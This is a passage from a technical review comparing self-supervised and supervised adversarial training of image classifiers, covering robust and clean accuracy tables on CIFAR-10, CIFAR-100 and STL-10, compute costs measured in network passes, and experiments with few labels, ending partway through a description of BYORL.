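$$L_f = -\sum_x \Big[\cos\big(T(x), S(x)\big) + \beta\,\cos\big(S(x), S(x^{adv})\big)\Big],$$

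with $\beta = 8$ by default. A second loss of the same form applies to the projected vectors, and ProFeAT minimizes the average of the two. The student also sees strongly augmented pictures while the teacher sees weakly augmented ones.

### Scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

| Network and encoder training | Scores from | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
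| **ResNet-18, with labels** | | | | | |
| PGD adversarial training | Luo and colleagues | 46.23% | 84.35% | 23.27% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | Addepalli and colleagues | 47.60% | 83.74% | 23.14% | 59.07% |
| **ResNet-18, without labels** | | | | | |
| RoCL | Luo and colleagues | 26.12% | 77.90% | 8.72% | 42.93% |
| RoCL | Addepalli and colleagues | 23.38% | 79.90% | 8.66% | 49.53% |
| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 37.62% | 79.32% | 15.68% | 45.34% |
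| ACL | Addepalli and colleagues | 39.13% | 77.88% | 16.33% | 47.51% |
| DynACL | Luo and colleagues | 45.04% | 77.41% | 19.25% | 45.73% |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 46.46% | 79.81% | 20.05% | 52.26% |
| DeACL, original teacher | Addepalli and colleagues | 45.31% | 80.17% | 20.34% | 52.79% |
| DeACL, better teacher | Addepalli and colleagues | 48.15% | 80.05% | 21.91% | 51.53% |
| ProFeAT | Addepalli and colleagues | 47.02% | 81.68% | 22.61% | 53.47% |
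| **WideResNet-34-10, with labels** | | | | | |
| TRADES | Addepalli and colleagues | 51.59% | 85.50% | 25.72% | 59.87% |
| **WideResNet-34-10, without labels** | | | | | |
| DynACL++ | Addepalli and colleagues | 45.50% | 80.97% | 20.58% | 52.60% |
| DeACL | Addepalli and colleagues | 48.85% | 83.83% | 23.82% | 52.92% |
| ProFeAT | Addepalli and colleagues | 51.95% | 87.62% | 26.81% | 61.08% |

In 2020, RoCL was at least 20 points behind PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and ACL was seven to nine points behind. By 2023, DynACL++ was ahead by 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. Luo and colleagues describe this as the first time a self-supervised method had beaten its supervised counterpart. The same DynACL++ encoder is 1.14 points behind TRADES, however, so whether it had caught up with supervised training in 2023 depends on which of these two standard supervised methods it is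 compared with.

Differences of about a point between papers also mean little, because different groups get different scores for the same method. The two papers' scores differ by 2.7 points for RoCL and 1.5 for ACL. Addepalli and colleagues copied most of their older ResNet-18 scores from the DeACL paper, but they retrained DeACL with their own SimCLR teacher. This raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.31% to 48.15%, a larger gain than most papers report for a new method. The new score is the highest label-free ResNet-18 result in the table, above ProFeAT's. Addepalli and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had no motive to inflate DeACL's score.

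The label-free encoders compare less well on clean accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they score two to seven points below the supervised ones. All of these networks score well below an ordinary ResNet-18, which classifies 93.02% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks.

The two columns together show where the errors come from. Subtracting the scores in the table gives the two parts of the robust error that Uesato and colleagues distinguish, here for CIFAR-10:

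| Network and encoder training | Wrong before the attack | Changed by the attack | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | 15.65% | 38.12% | 46.23% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 16.26% | 36.14% | 47.60% |
| ResNet-18, DynACL++ | 20.19% | 33.35% | 46.46% |
| ResNet-18, DeACL, better teacher | 19.95% | 31.90% | 48.15% |
| ResNet-18, ProFeAT | 18.32% | 34.66% | 47.02% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 14.50% | 33.91% | 51.59% |
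| WideResNet-34-10, ProFeAT | 12.38% | 35.67% | 51.95% |

With ResNet-18, the label-free encoders make more errors on clean inputs, but the attack changes fewer of their correct predictions to wrong ones. This would be expected if learning smoothness needs no labels and learning to classify does. It doesn't prove it, because changing the weight on the robustness penalty also reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The pattern also reverses on the larger network, where ProFeAT makes fewer errors on clean inputs than TRADES but has slightly more correct predictions changed by the attack.

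CIFAR-100 is harder for label-free training. With ResNet-18, every label-free encoder has lower robust accuracy than both supervised baselines. ProFeAT comes closest, half a point behind TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower.

The result is the opposite on STL-10. Luo and colleagues report 47.21% robust and 70.93% clean accuracy for DynACL++, against 29.21% and 49.38% for PGD adversarial training. Even ACL, with 33.24% robust accuracy, beats the supervised network. DynACL++'s 18-point lead in robust accuracy is probably due to scarce labels. Both methods used every available label, but only a small part of STL-10 is labelled, and supervised training can't use the rest. Self-supervised training doesn't have this advantage on the CIFAR datasets, where every training image has a label.

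### Larger networks

The gap between supervised and self-supervised methods can widen on larger networks. Going from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 adds 4.0 points to TRADES's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but DeACL gains only 0.7 points and DynACL++ loses a point. A self-supervised method that matches TRADES on ResNet-18 could therefore be several points behind on WideResNet-34-10, the network that most supervised papers use. ProFeAT is the exception, with a gain of 4.9 points.

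On the larger network, ProFeAT beats TRADES in robust accuracy by 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.09 points on CIFAR-100. Addepalli and colleagues trained ProFeAT three times and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.11 points, respectively, but they report none for TRADES. Their baseline also varies a little between experiments. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT loses its lead in clean accuracy, with both methods at 61.05%, but still leads in robust accuracy by about a point, 26.89% to 25.77%.

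A more serious problem is that this TRADES network is weaker than the original one. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the WideResNet-34-10 that the TRADES group released in 2019 and measured 53.08% robust and 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used the TRADES paper's perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and the network's own final layer instead of a new linear probe. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the 1.5-point gap between the original network and the retrained one. Compared with the original, ProFeAT is about a point behind in robust accuracy and almost three points ahead in clean accuracy. It is fair to say that ProFeAT is on a par with TRADES on CIFAR-10, but whether it is better depends on which TRADES network is used for comparison.

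Networks between these two sizes have scores for label-free training but no matching scores for supervised training. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Tang and Cao, 2024) introduced DAQ-SDP, another extension of DeACL. The student trains on four versions of each image, weakly or strongly augmented and clean or attacked, with separate batch-normalization parameters for each version. After epoch 60, the method also shifts the student's weights in the direction that increases the loss before each update, so that the encoder learns to tolerate small changes in its weights as well as in the images.

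| Network | DAQ-SDP robust | DAQ-SDP clean | DeACL robust | DeACL clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.12% | 81.76% | 45.31% | 80.17% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.22% | 84.57% | 47.99% | 82.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.49% | 85.22% | 48.24% | 83.32% |

On CIFAR-10, DAQ-SDP adds no robustness on ResNet-18, which its designers attribute to the small network's limited capacity. It adds a little over a point on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Its robust accuracy of 49.49% is between TRADES's 47.60% on ResNet-18 and 51.59% on WideResNet-34-10, so it could be higher or lower than that of a supervised ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, DAQ-SDP reaches 23.42% robust and 53.54% clean accuracy. Despite the larger network, its robust accuracy is about the same as that of the supervised ResNet-18 networks, and its clean accuracy is more than five points lower.

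### Outside help in label-free training

Some encoders that count as label-free have had help from other datasets or from labels. The clearest case is AdvCL, a 2021 method that adds pseudo-labels to adversarial contrastive learning. AdvCL gets them by clustering the features of a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Luo and colleagues replaced that model with one trained only on the dataset in question:

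| Pseudo-labels for AdvCL | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ImageNet model | 42.57% | 80.85% | 19.78% | 48.34% |
| From a model trained on the same dataset | 37.46% | 73.23% | 15.45% | 37.58% |

The replacement lowers AdvCL's robust accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, leaving it just below the older ACL on both, so its apparent progress over ACL came from ImageNet. The paper on ProFeAT lists AdvCL's 42.57% among the self-supervised baselines without marking the difference, so a reader who saw only that comparison would overrate AdvCL.

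ProFeAT's loss uses no labels, but labels still influence its training indirectly. It strongly augments the student's images with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image transformations. The search that produced this set scored candidates by validation accuracy, which requires labels to compute, so Zhang, Tang and Cao avoid AutoAugment.

The augmentation also matters to the comparison with TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, measuring robustness with GAMA, a faster attack they use in place of AutoAttack. ProFeAT's robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 25.29%, and its clean accuracy fell from 61.05% to 56.57%. TRADES scored 25.87% robust and 61.05% clean accuracy in the same setting, so ProFeAT would be behind on both measures without its augmentation scheme. ProFeAT's lead doesn't necessarily depend on labels, because it might do as well with TrivialAugment,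 which DAQ-SDP uses and which picks transformations at random without a search.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100 with a teacher trained on ImageNet images without labels, which added data but no supervision. ProFeAT's clean accuracy rose to 65.08%, but its robust accuracy was 21.52%, below the 26.81% of the WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-100.

### Label-free results since 2025

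The main addition since then is *ASTrA*, in which Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier self-supervised methods fix their PGD attack by hand and don't adjust it as the encoder changes. ASTrA adapts the attack during training and can be plugged into existing methods such as the ones above. Chhipa and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The best self-supervised method can still perform worse than a strong supervised network, so these results don't settle how ASTrA compares with supervised training.

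*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) proposes CF-AMC-SSL, which compares many small crops of each image and needs fewer than ten epochs. The paper is mainly about how much computation training takes. It evaluates encoders by their accuracy under PGD attacks, which can't be compared with AutoAttack scores.

The ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10 depends on the attack. Under PGD-20, DeACL has the highest robust accuracy at 57.09%, followed by ProFeAT at 54.50% and TRADES at 54.29%. Under AutoAttack, DeACL drops to 48.85%, the lowest of the three. For RoCL on ResNet-18, the drop is 16 points, from 39.54% to 23.38%.

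### Stronger supervised baselines

Supervised training has improved a great deal since PGD adversarial training and TRADES, mostly by using more pictures and larger networks.

RobustBench, which ranks robust networks by their AutoAttack accuracy, allows a rough comparison. Bunzel counts 98 networks on its CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 limit, with average accuracies of 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean. ProFeAT's best result is slightly below that average on robust accuracy, at 51.95%, and about equal on clean accuracy, at 87.62%. On CIFAR-100, the 38 listed networks average 32.12% robust and 66.61% clean, more than five points above ProFeAT on both. About a quarter of the networks on each list use additional data, and many are larger than WideResNet-34-10. RobustBench tests each network with its own final layer, which for a supervised network is normally linear too.

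In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) achieved one of the strongest results among networks of ResNet-18's size. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 and 100 million images from a generative model, and reached about 58.5% robust accuracy and 87% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is about ten points higher than that of the best label-free ResNet-18 in the table above, which has nearly the same architecture.

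The best result from training alone, for any architecture, is 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-94-16 with the TRADES loss on 300 million different generated images, mixing in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

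Most of the gap between that network and ProFeAT's 51.95% isn't due to the network's size. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-82-8, which reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy with 79 million parameters, less than twice the 46 million in a WideResNet-34-10. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

The highest score on the list, 75.28%, comes from modifying the same 73.71% network after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operation before every activation function to remove small variations around each channel's mean. If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. The idea is that an attacker exploits these variations, while the classifier hardly needs them. Clean accuracy stays almost the same, at 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, the operation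 raises the record for robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, with 75.13% clean accuracy.

Part of the 1.57-point gain may be gradient masking. The output is constant within the flattened range, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues apply the operation only after training because it would otherwise block the training signal. It blocks an attacker's gradient in the same way, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients. The 73.71% is therefore the safer estimate of what supervised training can do.

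Both records date from 2024 and are the best results on RobustBench, the standard list. As of July 2026, Bunzel found no network there from a later year. Researchers may have obtained better results since.

Even a perfect method probably couldn't reach 100% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing power one adds. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. Of these, 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, or showed something else. The estimated human accuracy is 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other attacked pictures right. This figure is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the research team, but it agrees with the curves.

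The 73.71% network was trained on 300 million images, several thousand times as many as the 50,000 CIFAR images used for ProFeAT, DeACL and DynACL++. The 22-point gap between it and ProFeAT therefore can't be attributed to labels alone. Label-free training could also use generated images, without needing to know their classes. A fair comparison at this scale would require training one of the three label-free methods on the same 300 million images with the same network.

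## Comparing the methods at equal computing cost

Most of the label-free encoders compared so far took much more computation to train than the supervised networks. RoCL, ACL and DynACL train for 1,000 epochs, while TRADES trains for about 110. Matching TRADES with ten times the computation is a weaker result than matching it with the same amount.

A fair comparison would give both kinds of training the same pictures and the same computing time, fixed in advance at, say, 50 hours on one kind of GPU. Researchers could then choose the number of epochs, attack strength and network size separately for each method, using held-out training pictures. The 50 hours would also have to include the computation for any teacher network and for tuning runs. None of the studies described here makes this comparison, and a limited search of recent preprints found no other study that fixes the computing time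 in advance. The available evidence consists of pass counts, training times and a few experiments with training that uses less computation.

### Counting network passes

The simplest measure is how often the whole training set goes through the network, normally forward to compute the loss and backward to compute gradients. Each PGD step needs one such pass, and the weight update needs one more. For an attack of $K$ steps,

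$$\text{passes} = \text{epochs} \times \text{attacked views per picture} \times (K+1).$$

Addepalli and colleagues count computation this way for most methods. The BYORL row is an estimate from the same formula. BYORL, an early label-free method from *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021), runs a 40-step attack on each of two views of every picture.

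| Method | Robust training | Ordinary teacher | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 110 × (10 + 1) = 1,210 | none | 1,210 |
| DeACL | 100 × 7 = 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| ProFeAT | 100 × 8 = 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| RoCL | 1,000 × (5 + 1) = 6,000 | none | 6,000 |
| ACL, DynACL | 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 1) = 12,000 | none | 12,000 |
| DynACL++ | 1,025 × 2 × (5 + 1) = 12,300 | none | 12,300 |
| AdvCL | 1,000 × 2 × (5 + 1) = 12,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
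| BYORL (estimate) | 1,000 × 2 × (40 + 1) = 82,000 | none | 82,000 |

DeACL and ProFeAT use relatively little compute because they separate self-supervised learning from adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed DeACL, reason that training without labels needs perhaps 10 times as many epochs, and that PGD makes each epoch perhaps 7 times as long. Doing both at once multiplies the compute by 70, compared with about 17 for doing one after the other.

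BYORL takes an estimated 68 times as much computation as TRADES, but about half of that computation adds very little robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a double-width ResNet-34, Gowal and colleagues measured 43.64% robust accuracy after training with 40 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, and 43.27% with 20. They tested with a strong set of attacks similar to AutoAttack. Training with very weak attacks failed, however, with five steps of plain PGD giving only 1.05% robust accuracy.

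Addepalli and colleagues call their count approximate, and it is somewhat inconsistent. It doubles the passes for ACL, which processes two views, but not for the SimCLR teacher, which also processes two. Doubling the teacher's passes would bring them to 2,000 and ProFeAT's total to 2,800. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast supervised adversarial training, uses a similar count and warns that it leaves out batch size and computational graphs, the records of intermediate results that a backward pass needs.

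### Training times

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AdvCL, lists the seconds per epoch for both supervised and label-free training. The first column below shows these times multiplied by the number of epochs. Fan, Liu and colleagues used four TITAN Xp GPUs, while Luo and colleagues used a single RTX 3090.

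| Method | Fan and colleagues, hours | Luo and colleagues, hours | Zhang and colleagues, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 3.9 | – | – |
| RoCL | 34.2 | – | 3.18 |
| ACL | 35.2 | 32.7 | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 105.0 | 105.0 | 12.60 |
| DynACL | – | 29.4 | – |
| DynACL++ | – | 30.3 | – |
| DeACL | – | – | 0.45 |

ACL takes about nine times as long as supervised training, which is close to the difference in pass counts, where ACL has ten times as many as TRADES. The pass count predicts running time poorly for other methods. RoCL uses half as many passes as ACL but takes nearly as long per run. AdvCL takes three times as long as ACL with only 8% more passes, because it compares more views of each image and adds a loss on pseudo-labels.

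Times are comparable only within a column, since hardware and code differ. But the two figures for AdvCL agree to the decimal despite the different GPUs, so Luo and colleagues may have taken theirs from the earlier paper. For RoCL, Kim and colleagues report 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 GPUs and add that the encoder is already good after half that time. BYORL took 19 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 cores.

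### Giving supervised training a larger budget

To match the computation in ACL's 12,000 passes, TRADES would have to run for about 1,090 epochs, but training a supervised network for longer can make it less robust. Supervised adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test pictures eventually falls while the network continues to improve on the training pictures. When Luo and colleagues trained a supervised network for much longer than usual, its test robustness began to fall after about epoch 100 and ended 12 points lower, whereas DynACL was still improving at 2,000 epochs.

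This is a real difference between the two methods, but it doesn't show that DynACL would do better with equal compute. Early stopping avoids using the final, overfitted network by checking robust accuracy on held-out pictures during training and keeping the best version. Gowal and colleagues do this for their supervised baseline with 1,024 validation pictures and report that it helps considerably. However, early stopping only prevents the drop in robust accuracy from overfitting, and most of the larger compute budget would go unused.

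Training a larger network is a better use of the computation. In the ProFeAT paper's figures for DeACL, an epoch on WideResNet-34-10 takes 9.4 times as much arithmetic as one on ResNet-18. If the same ratio holds for TRADES, its 1,210 passes on the larger network take as much computation as about 11,400 on the smaller one, slightly fewer than DynACL++'s 12,300. With roughly equal training computation and standard linear probes, supervised training therefore reaches 51.59% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about five points above DynACL++'s 46.46%. The larger network also takes more computation to run after training, which matters if someone needs a small model.

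Gowal and colleagues found that widening BYORL's network without adding images eventually stopped improving its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of its ResNet-34 raised robust accuracy from 41.30% to 43.24%, but doubling it again gave 43.19%.

Generated images give a supervised network new data to learn from, so longer training can keep improving it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy this way, but their training took over a thousand times as many operations as ProFeAT's robust training, which takes about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations for 100 epochs on WideResNet-34-10. Even counting the teacher, ProFeAT used hundreds of times fewer operations. Unequal compute can therefore make either kind of training look better, depending on which published networks one compares.

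### Shorter attacks and shorter teacher training

Addepalli and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to comparing the methods at equal compute, both on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10. In one, they trained TRADES, DeACL and ProFeAT with two attack steps instead of five. In the other, they shortened the training of ProFeAT's teacher. The pass totals below are estimates by the same rule as before, assuming TRADES ran for its usual 110 epochs. All scores come from standard linear probes.

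| Training | Passes | Clean | Robust, GAMA | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2 steps | 330 | 60.80% | 24.49% | 23.99% |
| TRADES, 5 steps | 660 | 61.05% | 25.87% | 25.77% |
| DeACL, 2 steps | 1,400 | 51.00% | 24.89% | 23.45% |
| DeACL, 5 steps | 1,700 | 52.90% | 24.66% | 23.92% |
| ProFeAT, 2 steps | 1,500 | 60.43% | 26.90% | 26.23% |
| ProFeAT, 5 steps | 1,800 | 61.05% | 27.41% | 26.89% |
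| ProFeAT, 5 steps, 500-epoch teacher | 1,300 | 59.62% | 26.75% | – |
| ProFeAT, 5 steps, 200-epoch teacher | 1,000 | 56.16% | 24.15% | – |
| ProFeAT, 5 steps, 100-epoch teacher | 900 | 49.37% | 20.86% | – |

Training with a two-step attack instead of a five-step one lowers ProFeAT's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points and TRADES's by 1.8. It cuts TRADES's passes by half but ProFeAT's by only a sixth, because the teacher accounts for most of ProFeAT's compute.

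Shortening the teacher's training is the more useful way to save computation. With 500 epochs of teacher training, ProFeAT needs about 1,300 passes, close to the 1,210 that TRADES needs with its usual ten steps. At that length, ProFeAT is 0.9 points ahead of five-step TRADES in robust accuracy under GAMA and 1.4 points behind in clean accuracy. With 200 epochs, it is behind on both, although it still uses more passes than five-step TRADES. Counting both of the teacher's views would raise ProFeAT's totals to 1,800 passes with 500 epochs and 1,200 with 200, making the comparison less favorable to it.

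On this evidence, TRADES is the better choice on a small computing budget, and ProFeAT is more robust once there is enough computation to train a good teacher. TRADES seems to gain little from additional attack steps. It scores 25.72% under AutoAttack in the ProFeAT paper's main comparison, which used ten steps according to the pass count, and about the same with five. However, these results cover only one dataset and one network, and the gaps are small. No one used TRADES's leftover passes to train a larger network or to train on more images.

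### Free adversarial training and smaller training sets

Free adversarial training needs no separate computation for the attack. One backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, but ordinary PGD training discards the weight gradient at every attack step. Free training uses both gradients to update the image and the network together, and it repeats each batch $m$ times so that the attack can build up.

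In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi introduce CF-AMC-SSL, which combines this with EMP-SSL. EMP-SSL is a label-free method that takes many crops of each picture and pulls their feature vectors toward the average. A second loss term keeps the features varied, so the method needs no negative examples. Each epoch is slow, but 30 epochs are enough, compared with the 500 used for their SimCLR baseline. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all models trained on one A6000 GPU. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD-20 at 8/255, using adversarial linear probes for the label-free encoders.

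| Training | Minutes | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, free, $m=3$, 300 epochs | 155 | 82.63% | 16.27% |
| Supervised, free, $m=7$, 300 epochs | 360 | 74.63% | 23.75% |
| SimCLR, 5-step PGD, 500 epochs | 934 | 72.86% | 16.81% |
| SimCLR, free, $m=3$, 167 epochs | 157 | 70.25% | 24.50% |
| SimCLR, free, $m=5$, 100 epochs | 157 | 69.97% | 30.84% |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops, 5-step PGD, 30 epochs | 530 | 76.55% | 28.49% |
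| CF-AMC-SSL, $m=3$, 10 epochs | 97 | 75.78% | 33.34% |
| CF-AMC-SSL, $m=5$, 18 epochs | 291 | 76.28% | 37.50% |

CF-AMC-SSL achieves twice the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained SimCLR encoder with about a tenth of the training time. The closest comparison in the literature to an equal-time test is between free SimCLR and free supervised training, which take 157 and 155 minutes. Free SimCLR's robust accuracy is 8 to 15 points higher than the supervised network's, but its accuracy on clean images is about 12 points lower.

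The supervised baseline is too weak for a conclusive comparison. Its robust accuracy is 16.27%, compared with 49.35% under PGD-20 for the ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained with TRADES. The baseline may have overfit. Running time grows in proportion to $m$, which implies that 300 epochs with $m=3$ amount to 900 rounds of weight updates over the training set, far past the point where Luo and colleagues saw robustness decline. The training attack may also have been too weak, since $m=7$ does better despite even longer training.

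CF-AMC-SSL is fast, but its robust accuracy is well below the 49.21% that Luo and colleagues report for DynACL++ under PGD-20. Its AutoAttack score with $m=3$ is 27.74%. The study gives no AutoAttack score for supervised training, and at least one of its other AutoAttack scores must be wrong, because the EMP-SSL encoder scores 23.93% at a limit of 4/255 and 26.57% at 8/255, although the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

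Another way to save computation is to train on fewer pictures. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose a subset without using labels. They compute the gradient of the ACL loss for each batch, then repeatedly pick the batch whose update should most reduce the difference between the features of clean and attacked pictures in a separate unlabelled set. This makes ACL and DynACL about four times faster with little loss of robustness on other datasets. It also let them run ACL on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million training pictures.

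A fourfold reduction would bring ACL down to the equivalent of about 3,000 passes, still two and a half times as many as TRADES. Supervised training can use the same idea. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) reports a two- to threefold reduction in training time for methods including TRADES, with slightly lower clean and robust accuracy.

### Spreading the cost over several tasks

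Fan and colleagues defend AdvCL's long training by arguing that it can be done in advance, after which one encoder can serve many classification tasks, each needing only a quick linear probe. In their timings, a standard linear probe takes 25 epochs of 5.58 seconds, or a little over two minutes. Adversarial full fine-tuning takes 57 minutes, and supervised adversarial training from a random start takes 3.9 hours.

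If pretraining costs $P$ hours, adapting the encoder to a task costs $a$, and training a new supervised network costs $s$, then pretraining is cheaper in total once the number of tasks exceeds

$$n = \frac{P}{s-a}.$$

With linear probes, ACL uses less compute than a separate TRADES run for each task once there are 10 tasks, and AdvCL does once there are 28. With full fine-tuning, the thresholds are 13 and 36. Judging by pass counts, DeACL and ProFeAT with linear probes need only two tasks, since each uses less compute than two TRADES runs. These figures assume that every task has about as many labelled images as CIFAR-10 and that the encoder works well enough on all of them.

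They also assume that supervised training must be repeated for every task, but the final layer of a supervised network can be removed and a new linear probe fitted on its features in the same way. The main supervised training run then also happens only once, and it takes less compute. Reuse therefore gives label-free pretraining a compute advantage only where the supervised encoder transfers so much worse that it needs retraining, or where no large labelled dataset exists to train it on.

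## Experiments that vary the number of labels

Every comparison so far has used all the training labels, even for encoders that learned without them. Label-free training would be more useful if it still worked when most of the labels were missing. To test this, researchers keep all the training images but only some of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the labels is about 5,000, and 1% is about 500, or 50 per class.

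Ordinary supervised training does badly with these numbers of labels because it can use only the labelled images. A stronger supervised baseline is adversarial training on pseudo-labels, which also uses the unlabelled images. The experiments below date from 2019 to 2024, so newer methods may have changed the ranking.

### Few labels and few pictures

Uesato and colleagues measured the effects of removing labels and of removing images, and found them very different. They call their approach unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). UAT-OT uses the smoothness penalty, and UAT-FT runs PGD adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels. UAT++, which adds the two losses, worked best.

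Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and added 32,000 more, once without labels and once with them. They did the same on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 1,000 labeled images and 60,000 additional ones. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack similar to PGD-20, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

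| Training data | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus unlabelled pictures (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same, with true labels for all pictures | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the additional pictures raise robust accuracy by 21.6 points without their labels and by 23.0 points with them. The low score in the first row is therefore almost entirely due to having too few pictures. Most of the difference between a label-free encoder trained on all 50,000 pictures and TRADES trained on 4,000 would likewise come from the number of pictures rather than from self-supervised learning.

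Carmon and colleagues found the same on SVHN with far more data. Their method, robust self-training, is close to UAT-FT but uses the TRADES loss in the final stage. With 73,000 labelled images, supervised training reached 75.3% robust accuracy against a PGD attack at 4/255. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it only to 86.4%.

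Pseudo-labels alone don't make a network robust. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with pseudo-labels but without adversarial examples, it classified 96.4% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

### Unlabelled pictures from another source

In those tests the unlabelled pictures came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, so people had already removed any that didn't belong to a class. Uesato and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection gathered by web search. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 32,000 of these pictures, UAT++ reached 48.6% under the same 20-step attack. That is 16.2 points above TRADES trained on the labelled pictures alone, but 5.5 points below UAT++ trained with unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-10.

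More labelling went into this result than the 4,000 labels. Most of the 80 million pictures show something other than the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Uesato and colleagues first kept only those found with matching search terms. They then ranked these by the confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, apparently using all of its labels. Someone with only 4,000 labels would have to choose the pictures with a weaker classifier.

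A result from Carmon and colleagues has the same problem. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 added pictures from the same collection, robust self-training beat a supervised baseline with 50,000 labels against their PGD attack. But they too selected the pictures with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels.

Additional pictures also help when every CIFAR-10 label is available. Robust self-training with the 500,000 pictures reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Uesato and colleagues got better results from 200,000 pictures than from 500,000, which they attribute to the larger set containing more irrelevant pictures. Under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, their gain over TRADES on a network of the same size was only 0.8 points.

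### BYORL

Pseudo-labelling works well with thousands of labels but much worse with hundreds. Gowal and colleagues designed BYORL for settings with so few labels. It adapts BYOL, an ordinary label-free method that learns by predicting one view of an image from another, without negative examples.

BYORL has two networks. The online network consists of an encoder, a projection head and a further small network called the predictor. The target network has the same encoder and projection head, with different weights, and no predictor. One training step runs as follows:

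1. Make two augmented views, $v$ and $v'$, of an unlabelled picture.
2. Pass $v'$ through the target network to get a target vector.
3. Attack $v$ within the perturbation limit so that the online network's prediction points as far away from the target vector as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the views swapped, and update the online network so that both of its predictions turn back towards their targets.
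5. Move the target network's weights a very small distance towards the online network's weights.

For one direction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BYORL}} = 2 - 2\,\cos\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\delta),\ \gamma_\xi(v')\big),$$

where $\kappa_\theta$ is the online network, $\gamma_\xi$ the target network and $\delta$ the attacker's change. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The weights in step 5 follow $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

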